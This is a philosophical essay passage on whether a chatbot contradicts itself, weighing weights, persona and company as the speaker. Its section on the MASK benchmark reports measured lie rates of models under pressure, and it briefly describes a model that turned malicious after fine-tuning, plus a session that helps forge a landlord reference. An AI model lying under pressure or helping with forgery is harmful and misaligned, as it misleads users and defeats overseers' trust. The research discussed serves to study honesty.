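Erratic answers also don't show that a model has no opinions. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to defend what they have said, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts. This rebuts a quick argument for the no-opinion reading, but it doesn't support either of the other readings.

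### Consistent probabilities, inconsistent answers

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a model's answers would conflict even if its probabilities were semantically coherent, which means that they respect the logical relations between questions. For example, the probability of a yes to "Is A true?" would equal the probability of a no to "Is A not true?" Some philosophers think instead that coherent probabilities would be enough to make a model consistent.

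Suppose such a model gives a 40% chance to a penalty of one month's rent, 40% to two months' rent and 20% to no penalty. Three tenants ask about it in separate sessions at temperature zero, so each gets the likelier answer. The model answers no to "Is the penalty one month's rent?" because no has a 60% chance. It answers no to "Is it two months' rent?" for the same reason. It answers yes to "Is it either one or two months' rent?" because yes has an 80% chance. The three answers cannot all be true, even though the probabilities behind them are consistent and the software made no random draw. With sampling, the model can also give opposite answers to the same question.

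It may not help to ask for probabilities instead. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model is torn between three forecasts about two events, A and B, that can't both happen:

| Forecast | Chance the model gives the forecast | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When a user asks how likely A is, the model gives the most likely figure, 30%. For B it gives 40%. For "A or B", two of the forecasts agree on 30%, which gives that figure a 60% chance, so the model answers 30%. To be consistent with its first two answers, it would have to answer 70%.

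Someone who bet on these figures would lose $40 whatever happened. She would pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens and $40 for one that returns $100 if B happens, and she would accept $30 for promising to pay $100 if either happens. If she won $100 on A or B, she would owe it on that promise. Someone torn between the same three forecasts would normally take a weighted average of them, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and the sum of the two, 46%, for either.

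Goldstein proves that the model's answers are incoherent, but he allows that the probabilities inside it may be coherent. He doubts that these probabilities amount to beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, he argues, whereas the software picks words because they are likely. He also distinguishes the model from a single conversation, which can be coherent even if the model's separate sessions are not. Once "30%" and "40%" are in the text, a capable model can calculate that the third answer must be 70%.

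The argument also works only if the model is uncertain. Goldstein expects that it always will be, because training to predict text rewards a model for spreading its probability over many continuations. But later training can narrow that spread, and on most of the clear questions that Graham and colleagues asked, recent models took the same position 20 times out of 20. The argument therefore applies mainly to close questions, where more uncertainty remains.

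Goldstein's result fits the uncertain-opinion reading well. If the weights make assertions, they contradict themselves, and would do so even if their internal state were faultless.

### Opinions from many authors

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson give a reason to expect inconsistency in the state itself. According to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, which summarises two of their papers, a model picks up views from very many authors during training, and no step in training checks these views against each other. The combined views may therefore be inconsistent even if each author's views are consistent, a problem that voting theorists call a discursive dilemma.

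Suppose three writers discuss the same lease. They agree that a tenant can leave without penalty if and only if the lease's break clause covers her and an email counts as notice.

| | The break clause covers her | An email counts as notice | She can leave without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second writer | Yes | No | No |
| Third writer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

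Each writer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A model that learned the majority view on each point would inherit that inconsistency. It would then answer yes in a session where it worked through the two conditions and no in a session where it repeated the usual verdict. This is one way different contexts could bring out incompatible opinions.

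In computational experiments, Betz and Richardson found that models formed their first judgements by combining the views in their training texts, and that discursive dilemmas could explain the resulting inconsistencies. This process combines the writers' views during training, not the model's own answers from different sessions.

They also tested a remedy in which the model wrote down its beliefs and what followed from them, then trained on that text. This removed a large part of the inconsistency but not all of it, and the result was similar when they measured degrees of belief instead of plain acceptance. A newly acquired belief also spread properly to related beliefs only through this kind of self-training. An ordinary chat changes no weights, so a tenant who talks a session out of its mistake does not change the opinions that other sessions draw on.

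### Looking for beliefs inside the model

All of this evidence comes from answers. Other researchers look at the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish these temporary states from the weights, which hold what the model has learned more permanently. To find out what the activations represent, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that tries to read a particular fact from them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which a model learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

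A probe for truth works in the same way. Researchers train it on activations from sentences they know to be true or false, and look for a direction (a particular combination of the numbers) that separates the two groups. If a model had such a direction, we could check where "This tenant can leave early" falls on it instead of relying on the model's answers.

Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and find no consensus that models have beliefs. An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later studies found a clearer structure in larger models, but one of them concluded that there are two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe might also be detecting something merely close to truth, such as what experts widely believe.

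Friedman and Duede mainly worry that probes can't tell belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on for some purpose, as a barrister may proceed as if her client were innocent. A person can accept different claims as the purpose and the stakes change, but she should change her beliefs only in response to evidence. If the weights support accepting the answer "yes" in one context and "no" in another, they may be no more inconsistent than a barrister who accepts different claims for different clients.

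In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*) used yes-or-no questions to find a truth direction in Gemma 3, an open model. In some of the training examples, they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly, so the direction had to separate true answers from false ones even when the model was meant to answer wrongly. They then fed the model scripts of conversations, as though it had taken part in them. In one script, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

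After the chakra script, true answers about chakras fell on the false side of the direction and false answers on the true side. The model's accuracy on those questions dropped from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, fell only from 99% to 95%, and its internal representations of those facts mostly stayed where they were. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations shifted back and forth as the model took each side. In both scripts, the answers moved along a direction that stayed the same.

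Lampinen and colleagues think this change is more likely to be role-play than a sign that one set of weights holds incompatible opinions. It occurred even when a different model had written the script, and it was much weaker when similar material appeared in obvious fiction. On their interpretation, the direction represents what counts as true for the character the model is playing, and an actor who plays both a believer and a sceptic needn't hold both views. They tested only a few conversations and could not show that these representations cause the answers. Neither tenant in the lease example asks the chatbot to play a role, so the closest comparison is the science questions, where the representations were fairly stable.

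### How MASK uses conflict between sessions

Researchers who test models for honesty already treat conflict between sessions as evidence. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something other than what one believes, with the intention that the listener accept it. They therefore need to know what a model believes. They define its belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The test has five steps:

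1. The researchers choose a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%.
2. They give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
3. Separately, they ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. If the claim is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
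4. Another model reads each answer and records which side it takes, if any.
5. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model counts as having no belief, and nothing it said under pressure counts as a lie. If it dodged the question under pressure, that is an evasion. If it had a stable belief and stated something incompatible with it, that is a lie.

MASK contains 1,500 such examples. Lie rates in the published table range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but were no more honest. The automatic verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a hand-labelled sample.

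Newer models from Anthropic do much better. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 an honesty rate of 91.7%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes another Anthropic report, gives Claude Mythos Preview 95.4% and Opus 4.6 90.3%. The comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 73.4%, if Anthropic scored its models as the original study did. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that scores have been reported for only a few of the frontier models released since the original study.

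The rule about unstable answers usually keeps MASK from recording a lie when a model's answers merely vary. If the 70% model's answers are all independent draws and pressure has no effect on them, its five neutral answers will agree only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), and MASK will record no belief in the other 83% of trials. When the five do agree, the answer under pressure will differ from them about 31% of the time. MASK would therefore record a lie in roughly 5% of trials (0.17 × 0.31) because of sampling alone.

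Under the same rule, a model can get a high honesty score without having stable opinions. A model that tossed a fair coin for every yes-or-no answer would score about 97%, because it would rarely seem to believe anything. Random answering is unlikely to explain the recent scores. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which is also some evidence against the no-opinion reading.

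### Does one believer mean one speaker?

Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the guide to a public version of the test, says it checks whether models "contradict their own beliefs". Taken literally, that assumes a single believer across sessions. If each session had its own beliefs, a neutral session that put the poverty rate above 5% and a pressured session that put it below would disagree, but that wouldn't show that either was lying. One group of MASK's examples avoids the assumption. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompt in these examples privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, so the researchers don't need to ask about its beliefs in other sessions.

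For the rest, the inference can work on the weaker assumption that the sessions share a source. The neutral sessions might be like colleagues who studied the same briefing as a spokeswoman. If they all say that the poverty rate is 11.4%, she probably knows it too, and if she gives the press a different figure, she is probably lying. Her colleagues' answers are evidence of what she believes because they studied the same briefing, even though they are separate people.

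But she needs to have absorbed the briefing, and Lampinen and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether a pressured session still represents the truth as true. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a message that removed the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. So the pressured session could usually recover the belief that the neutral sessions had shown. But the follow-up also changed the role, so it may show what the assistant believes rather than what the character believed when it made the statement.

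MASK therefore needs a common source of belief, and the weights are the obvious candidate. But the weights could supply the beliefs without making the statements. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the model, while questions about dispositions to act are primarily about the chatbot built on it. Asserting something is an action, so by that division, questions about who asserted what are primarily about the chatbot.

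Chalmers's objection that a model in the abstract processes nothing also counts against treating the weights as the speaker. Weights stored on a disk produce no answers until they are run. A defender of the weights can reply that the speaker is the weights as they run, spread over thousands of machines. That speaker is concrete, but it still can't retract an answer. If a tenant persuades one session that its yes was wrong, the weights don't change, and 70% of other people still get a yes. The developer can retrain the model, but then the correction is the developer's, and it doesn't reach anyone who relied on the earlier answer.

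The best argument for treating the weights as the speaker is a comparison with a man who can't form new memories. If he tells one visitor yes in the morning and another no in the afternoon, most of us would say he has contradicted himself, even though he doesn't know it. The weights also keep no record of either conversation. But if someone shows the man both answers, he can choose one, and nobody else is still giving the other. If a session chooses between the tenants' answers, other sessions can still give the one it rejected.

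Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also count against this view. Suppose two rival letting firms run the same weights on their own computers, and their chatbots give opposite readings of a standard lease. It would be odd to say that a single speaker works for both firms and has contradicted itself. The weights are better understood as a source of belief that the two chatbots share and that doesn't settle the question, much as two solicitors can pick up the same confusion from one lecturer.

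### Verdicts on Cases A to D

If we treat the weights as the speaker anyway, the verdicts are these:

| Case | Do the weights contradict themselves? | What the answers suggest about the weights' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A: identical prompts | Yes | Uncertain or absent |
| B: different wordings | Yes | Possibly incompatible opinions, if repeated sessions show that the answer follows the wording |
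| C: regenerated answer | Only if the first answer still stands | Uncertain or absent, as in Case A |
| D: same conversation | Yes, if the same weights gave both answers | Little on its own, because the second answer had a different context |

The charge in Case A would apply to nearly every chatbot. With enough users, even an unlikely answer reaches somebody, so the weights would contradict themselves on nearly every question where the model is slightly uncertain. In Case C, pressing "regenerate" may replace the yes for that tenant, but it doesn't withdraw the yeses the same weights have given other people.

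If the weights are only a shared source of belief, they assert nothing, so they do not contradict themselves in any of the four cases. The tenants' answers are then evidence about that source. The weights probably contain no settled answer in Cases A and C, and they may contain a real inconsistency in Case B. Any contradiction in Case D belongs to whatever spoke in that conversation.

Case D also shows that the weights are a poor match for the speaker the tenant hears. If the service switches models between the yes and the no, the two answers come from different sets of weights. Someone who treats the weights as the speaker then has to say that no speaker contradicted itself, although the tenant saw one assistant say yes and then no in the same conversation.

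## If the persona is the speaker, does it contradict itself?

In Case D, the tenant seems to hear one helpful assistant throughout, even if the weights change. Perhaps that assistant, the persona, said yes and then no. A persona could be a speaker in two ways. It might be a character that the software plays, in which case opposite answers resemble an inconsistency between two instalments of a story. Or it might be a real pattern inside the model that becomes active in one conversation after another.

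### A character in a story

In Arthur Conan Doyle's first Sherlock Holmes novel, Dr Watson has a war wound in his shoulder, but in the second it is in his leg. Watson narrates both books, so he gives incompatible accounts of his own injury. Readers assume that Conan Doyle forgot, not that Watson is a liar or that there are two Watsons.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot is a fictional character too. He borrows the idea of a prop from the philosopher Kendall Walton. A prop is an object whose features determine what people in a game of make-believe should imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. A chatbot's text works the same way. Mallory thinks it has no literal meaning, because nobody intended anything by it, but it leads the user to imagine that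 an assistant has answered her.

On this view, the tenants' two texts don't conflict outside the make-believe. The conflict can still do harm, because real things can determine what is true in a fiction. Baker Street is near Regent's Park, so Holmes lives near the park whether or not a story mentions it. Likewise, the tenants' real lease determines which of the imaginary assistant's answers is right. The tenants are also playing to learn something, much as people call Italy a boot to explain where a town is. A game in which the assistant misreads the lease has failed at that purpose.

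It is less clear whether both games contain the same character. The second Holmes novel is about the same Watson because Conan Doyle wrote it as a sequel, but nobody wrote the second tenant's session as a sequel to the first tenant's. Mallory says the character appears during a game played by the user, which suggests one character per tenant. Yet he also says Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has remained the same character while its software has changed, so some characters must outlast a single game.

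A stock character fits both remarks. Harlequin appears in hundreds of comedies with the same costume and tricks, but he can be married in one and single in another without inconsistency, because the plays don't share a history. Fresh sessions don't share one either. When the tenants compare answers and complain that "it" told them opposite things, they are treating separate sessions as episodes of one series. They are free to do that, and the series then contains a contradiction, but only because they combined the sessions.

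### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also describe a chatbot as playing a part. Its hidden instructions read like the opening of a script, which the model continues in character. They think a chatbot is closer to an improviser, whose character is still partly open, than to an actor who has studied a scripted part in advance. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules out some of them.

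They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. She asks yes-or-no questions and learns that the object is man-made, smaller than a shoebox and kept in the kitchen. Then she gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot says "a corkscrew". She presses "regenerate", and it says "a teaspoon". The procedure is theirs, but the objects in this example are invented.

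Both objects fit all the earlier answers, but a person who had chosen a corkscrew at the start would have had to name it both times. The two reveals follow the same text, so if that text and the weights had fixed the object, the second reveal would have matched the first. So no object was settled beforehand, and "I was thinking of a corkscrew" was a false report about earlier in the game.

Even if ten reveals all produce a corkscrew, the chatbot may have had no object in mind, because a corkscrew may just be the most likely continuation. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a private monologue that the user never sees. Models that reason before they answer could do this, as long as the note stays in the text they receive on later turns.

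Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the game into a classroom exercise with ten questions. The instructions told the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that it was thinking of an object, but didn't name one. In one game, the user established that the object was man-made and then asked "Is it relatively small?" 16 times from the same point. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. At that rate, two players would get opposite answers about 22% of the time (2 × 0.875 × 0.125). One game continued from a yes and ended with a lamp, while another continued from a no and ended with a car. This is one example from one model, but it shows directly that the object wasn't settled at the start. Even so, teachers who tried the exercise kept asking how the model initially chose its object.

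Students asked why a chatbot that improvises like this keeps giving the same answers to textbook physics problems. Tufino replies that a physics problem constrains the answer much more tightly than "I am thinking of an object" does. The software samples in both cases, but in the physics problem nearly all the probability is on one answer.

If regenerating the answer to the lease question turns a yes into a no, then nothing had settled which answer the chatbot would give, as in the game. But the lease had settled which answer was correct, as in the physics problem. In the game, "a corkscrew" and "a teaspoon" are equally good performances because there was never an object to be right about. With the lease, the assistant is playing someone helpful and knowledgeable. Shanahan and colleagues say that when a user asks such a character for the capital of France, the best way to stay in character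 is to answer "Paris". By the same standard, only the correct answer about the lease is in character.

### Personas as patterns in the model

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that base models tend to drift between voices and personalities, while models trained as assistants keep to that role more firmly. If the role is that stable, perhaps something inside the model sustains it.

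*Where is the Mind?* gathers evidence that a persona's traits correspond to something inside the model. Some of it comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find one, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. Pushing the activations along the resulting direction strengthened the trait, and pushing them the other way weakened it.

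Training a model on one task can shift it along these directions and change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then gave malicious answers on other subjects, and named Hitler when they asked whom it would invite to dinner. The most likely explanation is that the training moved the model along an "evil" direction that already existed.

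Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters by having three open models play 275 roles, including an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaging the activations for each role. A few directions captured most of the variation between roles. Four accounted for 70% of it in Google's Gemma 2, although it took 19 in Llama 3.3. The main direction in all three models, which Lu and colleagues call the assistant axis, ran from roles that resemble the trained assistant, like teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. In one long conversation, a model moved steadily away from the assistant end and began to describe itself as conscious. When the researchers held its activations near the assistant end, it stopped.

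Beckmann and Butlin use these findings to propose the model-persona view, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a running model's behaviour when a particular persona is active. If the assistant persona is active in a million conversations with one model, a single mind is speaking in all of them. If the same model plays its "evil" persona in another conversation, a different mind is speaking there. Beckmann and Butlin compare the view to the TV series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs several copies of an uploaded engineer named Chanda at once. The copies share his skills and temperament and know nothing of each other, but viewers still think of each one as Chanda.

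So if both tenants were talking to the assistant persona of one model, one speaker gave both answers. But the evidence for such a speaker is incomplete. Personas would need natural boundaries, since otherwise we couldn't say when two conversations contain the same one. The evidence is best for a region of activations around the assistant, weaker for an "evil" region, and weakest for one in which the model claims to be conscious. Only Lu and colleagues have mapped the space of roles in this way, and they used models smaller than the leading ones. In a small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin, the assistant's position on the axis affected how the model wrote its replies but hardly affected how it processed the user's messages, so the persona may be active only while it is speaking.

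A persona can also be real without extending beyond one conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that characters are real patterns, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real if describing it lets us predict events more efficiently than listing every physical detail would. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck talks to a volleyball he calls Wilson, but crediting Wilson with beliefs doesn't help predict where the ball will roll. Crediting a chatbot's character with beliefs and aims does help predict its behavior, and two users who test the same prediction can both see whether it fails.

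But Keeling and Street hold that the character exists only in the exchange between a user and the software. On their view, the weights contain a potential mind between conversations, and a conversation makes it actual. If they are right, the tenants' sessions produced two characters from one source. The two characters disagree with each other, and neither contradicts itself, which is also the result if each conversation is a speaker.

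### Same character, different bearer

The philosopher Michele Loi separates two questions that the model-persona view answers together: where a text came from and what character it shows. Regular users of Anthropic's Claude sometimes read an unfamiliar passage and think "this is so Claude". In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) asks what they have recognized. They can't simply have recognized where the text came from, because a person can write a good parody of Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to write like somebody else. Loi suggests they may have recognized a character, meaning an organized set of tendencies that appears across many subjects.

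Loi compares the persona's character to the style of the guitarist David Gilmour. A listener may recognize a new solo as Gilmour-like, and may be right about the style even if another guitarist is playing. Different bearers can therefore have the same character, and one bearer can persist while its character changes. Loi doesn't claim to have shown that Claude has such a character. He proposes tests in which people would judge passages without knowing the source and with the familiar catchphrases removed, and says that nobody has yet established the result.

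A commitment belongs to a particular speaker, so sharing a character is not enough to share a commitment. Suppose two letting agents trained by the same manager have the same manner, values and favourite phrases. If one tells a tenant yes and the other says no, they disagree with each other. We wouldn't ask the second agent to withdraw the first agent's answer just because they sound alike.

Beckmann and Butlin can reply that they are not relying on a resemblance, because the tenants' sessions use the same mechanisms in the same model. But they concede that nothing psychological connects those sessions. They also consider a case that looks much like the tenants'. In separate sessions, two users give the same persona credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. If each session believes the account it was given, one mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin find this no stranger than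 a person believing different things at different times. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs.

That reply doesn't help with Case A, in which both sessions received the same text. If one mind holds both views there, different experiences can't explain the contradiction, so we can't excuse it by comparing the mind to a person who learns new things over time.

### Does the persona's profile settle the question?

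*Where is the Mind?* describes the persona's mind as "many independent, active branches from a single initial node". That suggests dividing the persona's commitments into those all sessions share and those each session adds, as with the two branches in Case C. Every session starts from the assistant's profile, the stable values, traits and opinions that training gave it. Whether the persona has contradicted itself may therefore depend on whether its profile had already settled the question it was asked.

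Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether it is all right to forge a reference from a previous landlord. In one session it says no, and in the other it says yes and offers a template. Developers train their assistants to be honest and to avoid harm, and Anthropic has published a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have. There is also some evidence that a model's values belong to its persona. *Where is the Mind?* reports that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. With the usual assistant persona, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was high for phishing.

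The persona asserts that forgery is wrong only when it says so, not merely by being disposed to condemn forgery. Once it has said so in one session, it can explain and defend the claim in any other session where it is active, even without a record of the first conversation, because the reasons are part of its character. The argument from access, which was the best reason for treating sessions as separate speakers, is much weaker here. When the persona approves of forgery in another session, it goes against a position it could have defended there, so it is fair to say that it has contradicted itself.

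The lease is different because the two sessions disagree about it but the persona they share has no position on it. The developer finished shaping the assistant's character before either tenant pasted in the contract, and being honest and patient doesn't settle what a break clause means. The second session can defend the first one's reading only if it happens to reach the same reading itself. As with the corkscrew and the teaspoon, the profile didn't specify an answer, so each session supplied its own.

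We need independent evidence of the persona's profile, because if the profile were just the answers that never vary, a persona could never contradict itself. The developer's published description is one source, and measurements like Gilg's are another. We can also ask the same question under a different persona. If a model reads the lease the same way when it plays a pirate, its reading probably doesn't come from the assistant's character. This test is only a rough guide, since Lampinen's team found that a change of role can also change what a model represents as true.

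The shifting verdicts on the Reddit disputes suggest that some questions about values fail the test too. An assistant can firmly oppose forgery without having a settled view about who was to blame for an argument over tea.

A defender of the persona might say that the session that approved of forgery had slipped into another character, so two personas disagreed. That may be true, but the bad answer alone isn't enough evidence for it. Researchers could check an open model's position on the assistant axis while it was answering. If it was still near the assistant end, the assistant persona gave the bad answer. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't check this.

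### Can a character commit itself to something new?

The letting agent's character doesn't settle whether a tenant owes a penalty under the lease either. Yet when she says yes, she is committed to that answer. People take on most of their commitments by speaking, so it seems wrong to limit a persona to the commitments in its original profile.

The objection is right that saying something can commit the speaker to it. In Case D, the assistant commits itself to its yes by saying it, even though its profile left the question open, and its next replies have to take account of that. But the agent's Monday answer binds her on Tuesday because she is the same woman on both days, which we can establish without looking at what she said. Only the profile and the mechanisms behind it carry over between the tenants' sessions. If the profile doesn't contain the yes, the commitment doesn't extend beyond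 the session that produced it. To claim that it binds the persona in every session, we would have to assume that the persona is a single speaker across sessions, which is what the objection was meant to show.

A better version of the objection starts from the assistant's profile, which includes a general aim of answering correctly. Since the lease has a correct answer, this aim might commit the persona to the correct reading before anyone asks, just as the real Baker Street places Holmes near a park that the stories needn't mention. If the correct answer is no, the session that said yes failed to do what the persona aims to do. But this gives the persona only one commitment about the lease, which is to get it right, and failing to keep a commitment isn't self-contradiction, as when someone promises to be punctual and arrives late.

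The profile can also settle a question wrongly. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, so it says that France are the champions. If it says this in every session, the mistake is plausibly one of the persona's beliefs, and there is no contradiction.

### What "I" refers to

If the first tenant tells her neighbour's session "You told me the opposite", it may reply "I never said that". Whether the reply is true depends on what "I" refers to. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan argues that this can change with context. When a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" must refer to something larger than the conversation, because the conversation could change the model only through later training. When it says "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively",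 it refers to an earlier line in the same conversation. If the user then brings up a remark from another window, the chatbot can reasonably deny having made it.

This fits the division between values and leases. In "I would never help with a forgery", "I" most naturally refers to the assistant in general, so an exception in any session counts against the claim. In "I said yes because of clause 9", "I" most naturally refers to the speaker in this conversation.

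Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to look for the one thing that "I" really refers to, and he is content to let usage shift. We need to be stricter about commitments. If a chatbot says "I always check every clause", it can't dismiss a counterexample from another session by explaining that it only meant the current session, because the context in which it made the claim determines how far the claim extends. Settling what "I" refers to also isn't enough, because we still have to ask who asserted sentences that don't contain the word, such as "You can leave early without a penalty".

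### Verdicts on Cases A to D

The table covers the persona first as a character the software plays, then as a recurring pattern in one model. The part on the pattern compares the lease with the question about forgery, on the assumption that the assistant persona was active throughout.

| Case | Played character | Recurring pattern: the lease | Recurring pattern: forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical prompts | No, unless the users treat both sessions as one story | No, two sessions disagree | Yes |
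| B: different wordings | No, with the same exception | No, two sessions disagree | Yes, if the wording doesn't change the moral question |
| C: regenerated answer | No, if the second version replaces the first | No, each branch has its own answer | Yes, if the answer that approves of forgery still stands |
| D: same conversation | Yes, within one story | Yes | Yes |

In Case C, the order of the answers matters for forgery. If the user regenerates a yes and gets a no, the remaining answer agrees with the persona's values. If she regenerates a no and gets a yes, the remaining answer conflicts with those values, which the persona still holds even though the no is gone from the screen.

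Whether the persona contradicts itself in case D depends on whether it lasts from one answer to the next. Keeling and Street think that a character can survive gradual change over a long conversation, as a person survives growing up, but that a prompt designed to break its training may immediately replace it with a new one. The two accounts of the persona differ on what happens when the model changes. On Mallory's account, a character can keep its identity when its software changes, so the assistant that said yes can be the one that says no. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of mechanisms in a particular model, so a different mind gives the second answer, even if it has the same name and manner.

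## If the product or its company is the speaker, does it contradict itself?

The tenant who moved out because the chatbot told her yes can send her bill to the company behind it, but not to a persona or a set of weights. The company can reply, apologise and pay. It also stays the same from one session to the next, whichever model answers. If the company is the speaker, the two tenants' answers may be an ordinary contradiction, like that of a firm that tells two customers different things.

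### Does the product speak, or does the company?

People who say "ChatGPT told me" are naming a product. In one respect, the product fits Case D better as the speaker than the weights do, because it stays the same when the model changes halfway through the conversation. But when the tenant challenges an answer, either the session or the company responds, so the product has no separate role in answering the challenge. "ChatGPT contradicted itself" is best understood as shorthand for a claim about one conversation or about OpenAI.

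A company can speak when no employee is present. If a letting company's phone line plays a recording that says the office closes at five, the company has told callers when it closes. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, by Guido Löhr, quotes Green and Michel (2022), who hold that language programs perform "proxy speech acts" for the engineers who designed them, and that people and companies ultimately answer for these acts. But nobody at OpenAI chose the yes or the no about the lease the way somebody at the letting company chose the words of the recording.

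### What makes an answer the company's own

Companies are already responsible for words that no manager chose. Suppose the letting company employs a clerk to answer tenants' questions, and she tells a tenant that deposits come back within ten days. The company has then told him so, even if she is wrong, because it authorised her to answer questions. If that authority covered only correct answers, no company could mislead anyone through its staff. A company that installs a chatbot to do the same job has likewise authorised its wrong answers along with its right ones.

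Presentation matters too. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, lists choices a company makes about its chatbot: where it appears, how much branding surrounds it, which subjects it invites questions about, what account information it can see and whether it expresses uncertainty. A chatbot that greets the tenant by name inside her account and quotes her lease looks much more like an official source than one that only gives office hours.

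The commentary distinguishes a chatbot's authority from the customer's reliance on the chatbot, and notes that a statement can mislead the customer even if it doesn't change the contract. Reliance can't make something an assertion, since people also rely on barometers, which don't assert anything. Reliance mainly affects what the company owes the tenant after something has gone wrong.

A general-purpose chatbot differs from a firm's own chatbot. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, describes believing a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock. The retailer owns the warehouse, so it is reporting on its own affairs. Magnus argues that a general-purpose chatbot isn't an authority of any kind, because it models only language and not the world, and that its output is a claim no author has asserted. Many researchers would dispute that chatbots don't model the world, but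 the contrast with the retailer doesn't depend on that. OpenAI has never read the tenant's lease and has no position on clause 9. The letting company wrote the lease, and its answer to her question might even count as a decision not to charge her.

### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr accepts that companies must answer for some of what their chatbots produce. His main example is an imaginary future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and gets socks, Amazon owes her an apology. Amazon also has to answer for the device if it makes racist remarks or still makes mistakes after months of use.

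Ordinary statements are different. If Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't, Löhr thinks it would be out of place to resent Amazon, which could neither control nor foresee that sentence and can't find out why Alexa produced it. Yet the listener does seem to have a personal complaint. Unlike the duty not to drive drunk, which is owed to everybody, the duty to make one's assertions true is owed to the person addressed. But Alexa doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, meaning a commitment that no one can properly be held to. To close this gap, he thinks we could either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or deny that they speak at all, and he prefers to broaden the notion.

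Someone who assigns the commitments to the company can reply that the excuse about learning doesn't apply to the tenants, because their sessions changed no weights and the company had finished training the model before either of them asked. They can also reply that the company can foresee more than Löhr allows. It can't tell which tenant will get the wrong answer, but if the chatbot gives that answer 5% of the time, the company can be sure that some of its thousands of tenants will get it.

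The company can also owe something to a particular person. If a trainee clerk misinforms a tenant, the company owes an explanation to that tenant, not to the public, even if the trainee has left and nobody can say what she was thinking.

These replies work well for the letting company's own chatbot. For a general-purpose chatbot, they show only that the developer is responsible for the service as a whole, including how often it fails, and Löhr already grants most of that. A developer can be responsible for a service without having asserted each sentence it produces. If OpenAI didn't assert the "yes" about the lease, the commitment belongs to the conversation or to nobody, and Löhr's gap remains for general-purpose chatbots.

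### The Air Canada decision

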